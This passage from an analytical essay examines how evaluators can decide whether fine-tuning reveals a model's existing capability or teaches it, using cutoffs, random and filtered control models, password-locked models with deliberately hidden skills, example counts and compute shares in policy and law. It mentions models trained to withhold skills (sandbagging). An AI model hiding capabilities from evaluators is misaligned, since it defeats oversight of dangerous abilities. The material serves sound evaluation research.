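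Defenders can reply that a better prompt would have worked, such as one that begins with a few answered questions. That is true for many base models, but the reply relies on the evaluator's ability to find such a prompt, and it seems weaker for models trained to hide a skill. Defenders can also borrow Harding and Sharadin's reply that the fine-tuned model's success is evidence about the original. But then they need a limit after all, because they have to say how much fine-tuning is too much for the success to remain good evidence.

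### Answer two: fine-tuning counts up to a cutoff

Most of the proposals in this debate rest on this view. Its obvious weakness is that there seems to be no natural place to draw the line between elicitation and teaching. If training on 1,000 examples is elicitation, one more example can hardly turn it into teaching. Repeating that step enough times would make a whole pretraining run count as elicitation.

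A cutoff can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural boundary. No one becomes an adult on a particular day, but the law sets an age of adulthood, and it classifies 5-year-olds and 50-year-olds correctly. Evaluators, however, disagree about cases near the cutoff, and those disagreements have consequences. For example, a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a strict cutoff, under which fewer dangerous capabilities count as the model's own. Setting the cutoff before the test prevents the worst abuses, but the cutoff could still be wrong.

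A better defense would be to find a real difference for the cutoff to follow, and Aristotle's account suggests there is one. De Haas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, stresses that Aristotle's stages of knowledge are distinct more than they are degrees of the same thing. Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, find only a difference of degree between fine-tuning and other training. Both could be right. Water on a stove heats gradually, but at some point it boils. Training could likewise proceed by small, similar updates while its effect on the network changes from adjusting a computation to building one. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

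### Answer three: capability is a matter of degree

Perhaps having a capability is a matter of degree, and it is a mistake to demand a yes or no. On Vetter's account, potentialities come in degrees, and even something very unlikely to break has some potentiality to break. Likewise, a model could have a capability to a greater degree the less training it needs.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to facts. The study fine-tuned models on pairs of terms and codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, which gives each medical sign or symptom an identifying code. It measured how quickly each model learned the pairs, not only whether it learned them. The rate depended partly on latent knowledge present before fine-tuning, and the same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another. The study suggests an explanation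 it calls somewhat speculative, that a weak existing association leaves fewer plausible codes to choose from.

The scale is informative, but it mixes up at least two things: how well a model performs without fine-tuning, and how many examples it needs to reach a given score. Suppose model A scores 60% without fine-tuning and needs 10,000 examples to reach 90%, while model B scores zero and needs ten examples to reach 90%. A is more useful today, but B is probably closer to having a capability that something obstructs. We can't use a single number to rank how much of the capability each model has without giving one of these facts more weight.

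Fast learning may also reflect an easy task. Almost any network, even a randomly initialized one, can learn to print one fixed sentence from a single example, but this doesn't show that the random network already had the capability to a high degree. Evaluations also often inform yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model. Somebody will then have to choose a cutoff on the scale, which will again be open to the complaint that it's arbitrary.

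### Answer four: every claim names a budget and a purpose

An evaluator could say "With at most 500 examples and ten hours on one GPU, an outsider could get working malware from this model" instead of "The model can write malware." The more specific claim includes the amount of data and compute, and another evaluator can check it.

Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a user can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model itself can't. Most safety decisions concern what users can do. If ten hours of fine-tuning give an outsider a dangerous tool, the danger is the same whether the fine-tuning uncovered an existing capability or added a new one.

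The main objection to claiming that a model can learn a task within a given budget is that this doesn't answer the original question of whether the model already had the capability. A random network can learn to pass simple tasks from 500 examples, so for those tasks the claim is just as true of a network that has learned nothing. Two evaluators with different budgets can also report opposite results without contradicting each other, and a developer can choose the budget that gives the result it wants. If a new training method later needs only 50 examples to reach the performance that used to take 500, an earlier finding that 500 weren't enough loses most of its value, though the model's weights haven't changed.

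A decision about release depends on what outsiders can do with the model, so the objection has limited force there. The fine-tuning budget should then reflect the resources those outsiders have. But some claims are about the model's past, such as the claim that pretraining gave it an ability to reason and later training only brought it out. Supporting those claims requires, besides a budget, a reason to think that the fine-tuning supplied too little to account for the result.

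### What a good cutoff has to do

A cutoff has to exclude a randomly initialized network. The fair comparison is a network with the same architecture, fine-tuning data and number of updates, but no pretraining. If that network also passes, the result can't show that pretraining gave the original model the capability.

The cutoff also has to include models that have the capability but don't show it because they refuse, use the wrong answer format, or, in the case of base models, continue the text instead of answering. Removing these obstacles can take more than a handful of updates, so a very low cutoff could wrongly exclude some of these models.

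The cutoff should remain sensible as models grow. Suppose fine-tuning may change no more than 0.1% of the weights. That allows a million changed weights in a model with a billion, but a billion in a model with a trillion, which is enough to make up a whole language model. Fine-tuning could then teach the larger model a great deal while staying within the limit. A fixed limit on the number of training examples can also become too loose if larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something new.

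Finally, evaluators have to be able to measure the limit. A limit defined as a share of pretraining compute is little use to someone who doesn't know how much compute the developer used. An outside evaluator with only API access can't see how far the weights moved. The limit also can't depend, as the Codex paper's definition did, on evaluators already knowing which techniques elicit a capability and which teach it.

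A limit must be tight enough to exclude the random network and loose enough to include the withholding model. Whether any limit does both depends on the task. If the withholding model needs 500 examples before it stops withholding its knowledge of chemistry, and a random network would need 10 million to learn the same chemistry, any cutoff between those numbers classifies both correctly, and it hardly matters that the exact choice is arbitrary. But if the task is to judge whether parentheses balance, the random network might need 2,000 examples and the withholding model 5,000. Every limit on the number of examples would then misclassify at least one of them, so the evaluator would have to measure something else.

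## Choosing comparison models whose answer is known

Suppose a model answers 5% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 70% after fine-tuning on 200 examples. An evaluator may want to know whether the same examples would help a model that had never read any chemistry just as much. To find out, the evaluator can repeat the fine-tuning on comparison models, or controls, that are already known to have or lack the capability. Researchers who study the internals of language models had to solve a similar problem several years ago.

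### The debate about probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal states as input. For example, researchers trained probes to tell nouns from verbs using only a language model's vector for each word. When a probe did well, they often concluded that the model had encoded parts of speech. Critics replied that the probe might instead have learned the task from the tens of thousands of labeled sentences it was trained on. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the internal states preserve everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, which is close to the trivialization objection.

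Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe had to memorize them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

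They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe could memorize almost any tagging, so its high score on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a point.

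Hewitt and Liang also tested a network with random weights that ran on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe scored almost as well on this network as on ELMo's second layer (96.3% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). The probe on the untrained network seems to have relied much more on recognizing individual words. The accuracy scores alone would suggest that training ELMo's layers had achieved almost nothing.

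Control tasks have their own critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags reward pure memorization and don't resemble language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that the probe does all the work on a control task. A network can help there too, by keeping each word easy to recognize. (Another reply, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replaces accuracy with a count of bits.)

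Researchers still use selectivity, but they now fit the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

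### Three controls for a fine-tuning result

Hewitt and Liang kept the network and changed the task. For fine-tuning it is more useful to keep the task and change the network. Testing on new questions already rules out plain memorization, but a model may have learned real chemistry from the examples, and that would carry over to new questions. An evaluator needs three comparison models:

- **A known positive** has the capability but doesn't show it. If fine-tuning fails to bring the capability out, the method is too weak, and the tested model's failure means little.
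- **A known negative** is a working language model that lacks the capability. If it passes after the same fine-tuning, the method is strong enough to teach, and the tested model's success means little.
- **A randomly initialized network** with the same architecture shows whether the task required pretraining at all.

Only the random network certainly lacks the capability, but it is too weak a comparison to use alone. It can't read English, so it would fail a chemistry test even if the fine-tuning examples could teach chemistry to any model that can. The known negative can read English, so it can be used to test whether the examples teach chemistry.

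Suppose the known positive reaches 70% after 50 examples and the known negative after 20,000, while the random network still hasn't reached it after a million. A tested model that needs 200 examples behaves much like the known positive. One that needs 15,000 behaves like a model that is learning the subject, even though it needs far fewer examples than the random network. If it needs 1,000, the controls don't show whether it already had the capability.

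### Known positives: skills behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created known positives by deliberately hiding models' skills. They used models with about 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining a bug in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt began and ended with a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong.

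We know the right verdict because the password contains no programming or mathematics. A model that solves problems only after reading the password must already have the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password, and tested them on other problems. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole written solution is more informative and harder to memorize than a multiple-choice answer.

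Greenblatt and colleagues checked in several ways whether the demonstrations could have taught the skill. They knew each model's score with the password before any unlocking, and fine-tuning brought the model close to that score on every task except code explanations. They also fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one branch of mathematics, which could hardly teach the contents of other domains. This usually recovered as much performance in the other domains as demonstrations from all of them did, though results on MMLU varied by subject. It worked even when each domain had its own password.

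Another check was to fine-tune on the weak model's answers, which should have taught nothing useful. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the unlocking may come from any training that disturbs the lock. This increase was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations.

The known positives also showed where fine-tuning falls short. On code explanations, training on reference answers left the model well below its score with the password. On mathematics, reinforcement learning worked poorly when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then produced too few correct solutions to reward. An evaluator without the password would have underrated the model in both cases.

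### Known negatives: models that never read the subject

The most direct way to get a model that lacks some knowledge is to remove the subject from its pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology related to biological weapons, pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Its strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms, or 8 to 9% of documents.

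Their test was a multiple-choice benchmark on which always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They first removed 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one scored 33.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The filtered model might also have scored lower only because the filter removed quiz-like text and left it unfamiliar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the filter. Both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed just under ten, so the filtered model did know less.

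They then fine-tuned filtered models on the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed, and the models were highly resistant to this training. It ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the pretraining total. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saying that the models took up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance.

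Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data and later fine-tuned on them. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, needed 14 to 24 exaFLOP (10^18 FLOP each) of fine-tuning, costing $47 to $79, to match a model trained on the unfiltered data at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins. It needed only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP to match that model at predicting the effects of mutations. So the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to catch up can differ several-fold depending on the measure.

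A medical experiment shows that prediction error can be a misleading measure of capability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model with a billion weights after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned it on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. This took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The model is unlikely to have learned much medicine from so little text. Prediction error also depends on the phrasing and layout of medical papers, which a model can probably pick up quickly. An evaluator using prediction error would therefore see the known negative pass after very little fine-tuning.

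The kind of filter also matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens inside documents. They also fine-tuned a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which is training meant to suppress knowledge. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned one to match the unfiltered model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. The factor of 1.5 leaves very little room for a cutoff that separates the document-filtered model from the unlearned one.

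### How controls can mislead

A planted skill may be easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they trained their models specifically to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the good behavior unusually easy to elicit. Their locks were also simple, with only one condition to undo.

They tested part of this concern with small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned all the functions before acquiring the lock. Others trained with the lock from the beginning and needed two to four times as much data to unlock. If evaluators set a cutoff just above what password-locked models need, they may wrongly conclude that a model with a naturally hidden skill lacks it.

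Filtered models can have the opposite problem, because filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier differed from their reference labels on 11% of tokens. They also note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Such traces let a known negative learn faster than a model with no such exposure would, which makes fine-tuning look better at teaching than it is.

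Looking for traces with a probe brings back the original debate. Rathi and Radford found that probes on filtered models could pick out medical tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered models. They think the filtered models may only be separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The probes' difficulty in telling neurology from infectious disease supports this.

A model known to lack a capability can also learn it too slowly to be a fair comparison. Glarou and Jaggi trained a second filtered model, which they regularly updated throughout pretraining to make medical text less likely. It needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model on PubMed, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. Neither model had learned medicine in the ordinary way, so the difference can't simply reflect how much medicine each one lacked. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed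 model retained less medical knowledge or organized its knowledge differently. In either case, using a model trained to resist a subject as the comparison leads to underestimating how well fine-tuning can teach that subject.

Finally, a random network may fail because its training went badly. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is usually much lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0003 for pretraining and 0.00002 for fine-tuning, 15 times lower. A random network trained at the lower rate could fail because its weights barely changed, and too high a rate can make training unstable. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, chose for each model the learning rate that reached the target fastest. O'Brien and colleagues found in some runs that raising the rate gradually at the start made fine-tuning more stable.

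Researchers should train the random network with the same care, using its own learning rate and several random starts. They should also train it on an easy task that its architecture is known to be able to learn from scratch. If it fails that task too, its failure at chemistry can't show whether chemistry required pretraining.

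## Counting the training examples

The simplest cutoff is a number of training examples. Before the test, an evaluator chooses a passing score and a limit, N. If the model reaches that score after fine-tuning on N examples or fewer, the evaluator concludes that it already had the capability. If it needs more, the fine-tuning counts as having taught it. The rationale is that a few hundred examples can't contain a skill as large as mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from earlier training. Evaluators can also apply this cutoff through a fine-tuning API, without seeing the model's weights.

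### A thousand examples for an assistant

In 2023, developers often used very large datasets, some with millions of examples, to turn base models into assistants. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used a thousand to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already continue text like a forum troll, a textbook or a helpful expert, and fine-tuning selects the expert. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

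LIMA is a version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 other prompts with those of existing assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and in 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

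Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples 16-fold did not improve the quality of a smaller LLaMA model's answers. Adding a different kind of example did help. LIMA, whose training set contained no conversations, failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46.

If a model already has a capability, the hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough to bring it out. The cutoff relies on the reverse inference, that if a few examples are enough, the model already had the capability. This inference holds only if a model can't learn something new from a few examples. LIMA's results don't test that, even if it is hard to believe that 30 dialogues taught a network how to hold a conversation. The comparison also included only finished assistants and not the original LLaMA, so there is no score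 from before fine-tuning to compare with the result.

### A thousand examples for mathematics, then one

Politeness and layout are easy cases for the hypothesis, but in 2025 several teams reported similar results for competition mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions with long worked solutions written by a Google model. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a much smaller Qwen model with reinforcement learning on a single problem.

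| Fine-tuning run | Examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| | | MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| | | MATH500 | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | MATH500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024 is a harder American contest. The two reports give different starting scores for the same model on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little.

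Muennighoff and colleagues explain their result by supposing that the ability to reason is "already present in our model" and that fine-tuning activates it. Ye and colleagues call the amount of training required the elicitation threshold. They argue that it depends on how much knowledge the model already has and how well the examples demonstrate how to use it, not on the difficulty of the task. In the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), one of the researchers behind s1, draws the same conclusion from the thousand examples.

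Two other findings support this view better than the number of examples does. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of their worked solutions as correct. A model is unlikely to have learned most of its mathematics from solutions that are wrong almost half the time, though it could easily have learned to work at length and check its steps. As a control, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but weaker pretraining in mathematics, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model, so the examples weren't enough by themselves. But better pretraining could have sped up the newer model's learning as well as added to its knowledge, and the control doesn't separate these two effects.

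In the reinforcement learning experiment with a single training problem, one of the two problems that Wang and colleagues study most closely asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7 (the answer key has 12.8, which is slightly off). Before the reinforcement learning, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts. Since the model could already nearly solve the problem, training on it can't have taught the model much mathematics.

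But "one example" leaves out most of the training. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem at every step, so a thousand steps meant more than a million graded attempts. Wang and colleagues also used an earlier training run on all 1,209 problems in their pool to help choose their problems, although most of the others they tried also raised the score by about 30 points or more. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers, so the starting score understated the model's mathematical ability. When they removed the grading and trained only with a term that encourages more varied outputs, the score still rose by 27 points. That is good evidence that the model could already do much of this mathematics, since nobody told it which answers were right. The evidence would be almost as good with a hundred ungraded problems, because it depends on the absence of grading and not on the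 number of problems.

### Critics who kept adding examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples per task. Accuracy kept rising in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. It was proportional to D^(1/b), a power law in which D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b is 5, ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by about 1.6, so a model that scores 20% after 100 examples would score about 32% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000.

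They also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how LIMA measured success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math word problems. On GSM8K, a test made of such problems, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the math copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time. LIMA's main results were also preference judgments, which can evidently depend more on style than on correctness.

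In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) limited which part of the network could change, rather than the number of training examples. They froze all of the base model Llama 2 except the output layer, the final matrix that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate Meta's finished chat model. The result matched the chat model's scores on tests for toxic and unsafe answers. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-weight model rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Averaged across two model sizes, training the output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain over the base model.

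In one example, the model with the new output layer correctly worked out the cost of three kinds of pastry but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. Chen, Perin and colleagues attribute the part of the gain that this model lacks to reasoning and the use of context, which they think a change to the output layer can't supply. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

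### The reply about a stated score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) answer both criticisms in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, which restates the hypothesis in terms of program length. They say the hypothesis should be about reaching a stated score, and a model can reach a high score with very little help even if it needs far more to reach the highest possible score. They also see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a change to the output layer can achieve. In their tests, training that layer alone was an inefficient way to adapt a model.

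I find no good answer to the first point on the critics' side, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on the passing score.

With b at 5, the model above needs about 760 examples to reach 30% and about 5,800 to reach 45%. Under a limit of 1,000 examples, the capability counts as already present if the passing score is 30%, but as taught by fine-tuning if it is 45%. Because the choice of passing score largely determines the verdict, the two verdicts are consistent only if each is reported with its score.

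### What a count leaves out

Training examples differ in length and content. LIMA's averaged 750 tokens. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which may be why Greenblatt and colleagues needed far more multiple-choice questions than full solutions to unlock a hidden skill. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models fine-tuned on these examples beat models fine-tuned on curated sets, including LIMA's, when GPT-4 and PaLM-2 judged the responses.

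The choice of examples also carries information that the count doesn't measure. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. Fine-tuning on the selected examples gave 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the pool and 53.3% for the whole pool. Ye and colleagues used strong reasoning models to filter tens of millions of problems. When they fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 examples from another dataset, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. An evaluator who had tried only that dataset would have concluded that even 100,000 examples weren't enough.

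The training method matters too. A supervised run may use each example 15 times, while a reinforcement learning run may use it a million times. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523, and that reinforcement learning can suit small models with little data better than supervised fine-tuning. So the same model could fall on either side of a limit depending on who trained it and how.

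### Fast learners

The most serious problem is that a small count may show only that a model learns quickly. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about them correctly. After fine-tuning on one question and answer per event, it answered 65% correctly. It had trained on those same questions, but its score on new questions that required combining an event with another fact also rose, from 12% to 37%.

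A limit of 1,000 examples would imply that the model already knew the news. A limit of 50 would avoid that mistake, but it would imply that the password-locked models that needed a few hundred multiple-choice questions lacked knowledge they certainly had. No single limit classifies both cases correctly. An evaluator could set a separate limit for each kind of task, but would then need controls for each one.

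This problem is worse for larger models if they learn new things from fewer examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger Llama models consistently scored higher than smaller ones after training on the same number of examples, and that the advantage could grow with more data. But larger models probably also know more before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the advantage comes from faster learning.

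An invented rule shows the problem clearly. Suppose an evaluator makes up an operation, a ◇ b = 3a − b, and asks a model for 7 ◇ 2. The right answer is 19, but the model hasn't been given the rule, and it fails all 100 test questions. After the evaluator fine-tunes it on 40 examples, such as 4 ◇ 5 = 7, it gets 95 of 100 new questions right. Any limit of 40 or more training examples would imply that it could already compute ◇ before fine-tuning, even though the rule didn't exist when the developer trained the model.

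The model could already multiply and subtract, and pretraining had made it more likely to guess simple formulas than complicated ones. With so few likely formulas, even one example can narrow the choice considerably. The count of 40 examples doesn't show whether fine-tuning supplied only the meaning of the symbol or something more. The evaluator can check by putting the rule in the original model's prompt. If the model then scores 95 without fine-tuning, it already had the arithmetic, and the examples supplied only the symbol's meaning. If it still fails, fine-tuning did more than that.

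### The same examples on a random network

A randomly initialized network trained on forty examples of ◇ could memorize them, but would probably get nearly all new questions wrong.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the comparison on ordinary tests with Olmo3-7B, an open model. On GSM8K, a randomly initialized version scored at most 1.1% with any of their methods, against 67.6% for the pretrained one. Those methods included training on the full dataset, so a limit of 1,000 examples easily excludes the random network here. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network may do this well because gibberish satisfies some of the instructions, such as one to avoid commas. An evaluator who set the passing score at 25% would credit a random network with following instructions, so the passing score has to be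 well above what such a network can reach.

When the random network fails, pretraining must have contributed something, but that could be the skill itself or the ability to learn it quickly. With ◇, the random network fails and the pretrained model succeeds, although neither had learned the rule beforehand.

Invented tasks can help test whether a model learned a subject from the fine-tuning examples, much as Hewitt and Liang's random word tags did for probes. Suppose a model needs 30 examples to pass a chemistry test and 40 to learn an invented subject of similar difficulty. Then 30 is about what we would expect if it were learning the chemistry from the examples. If it needs 3 for the chemistry and 400 for the invented subject, fast learning is a much less likely explanation. Making the invented subject equally difficult is hard, because real chemistry resembles other things the model has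 read. That resemblance could make chemistry quicker to learn even for a model that had never seen any chemistry.

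## Measuring fine-tuning compute against pretraining compute

A limit on compute counts every pass through the fine-tuning data, whereas a limit on the number of examples is the same for one pass as for ten thousand. The evaluator divides the FLOP used for fine-tuning by the FLOP used for pretraining and compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance, such as 1%. If the model passes the test within that limit, the evaluator concludes that it already had the capability. The rationale is that if a skill took a whole pretraining run to build, 1% of that compute shouldn't be enough to build it again.

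### Six operations per weight per token

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contains an estimate that developers and regulators still use. When a network processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much. Training compute is therefore roughly

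C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, including repeats. The estimate ignores the part of the cost that depends on the length of the context, which is small if the network is wide enough for its context.

LIMA, the assistant made with a thousand examples, started from a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights. Pretraining that model on about 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it for 15 passes over 750,000 tokens, or 11.25 million tokens in total. This took about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/124,000 of the pretraining compute. The version they tested came from between the 5th and 10th pass, so it had used only between 1/370,000 and 1/190,000. Fine-tuning this small would count as elicitation under any plausible limit.

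N cancels out of this calculation, so when the trainer updates all the weights, the share is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens. Adapters don't reduce this share by much. About half of the backward pass calculates changes to the weights, and training skips that half for frozen weights, so compute falls from about 6 to about 4 FLOP per weight per token. An adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the original matrix therefore still needs about two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning.

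Counting repeats makes a large difference for the reinforcement learning run on a single mathematics problem. If its million or so attempts averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled about a billion tokens, 90 times as many as LIMA's training processed.

### Limits in company policy and law

Several rules already contain limits on fine-tuning compute or cost. They were written to settle who has to take which precautions, not to define what it means for a model to have a capability.

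The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) came closest to proposing such a cutoff. Anthropic assigned a model to AI Safety Level 3, which required stronger security, if it could do certain dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work included fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and supporting software. Anthropic was worried that somebody might steal a model and fine-tune it, and thought 1% would almost certainly be enough to remove refusal training. It wanted the level to reflect "the model's underlying knowledge and abilities", which sounds much like a claim about latent capability. But Anthropic didn't argue that 1% is too little to teach a model something new, and it didn't need to show that to decide how well to guard the weights.

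The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting how they trained them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than an indicative threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission explains that the threshold is high enough that most companies that fine-tune models don't become providers.

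The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly. An evaluator needs to infer that fine-tuning below some threshold adds no new capability, and the Commission doesn't make that claim. The rule also exempts the original provider, whose further training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). Two identical training runs can therefore have different legal results depending on who carries them out. That is reasonable for allocating duties, but who carries out a run doesn't affect what the model could do before it.

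In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They treat compute as a proxy for changes in behavior, and they want experiments to test how well it predicts those changes for each training method. They also point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A share of pretraining compute that is ample for removing refusals may therefore be far too small for teaching chemistry.

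California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, set its fine-tuning threshold at a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of the original model's. The bill's strictest duties would have applied to developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and made the fine-tuner its developer. An earlier draft, quoted in the commentary *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute.

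### Why the random network fails this test

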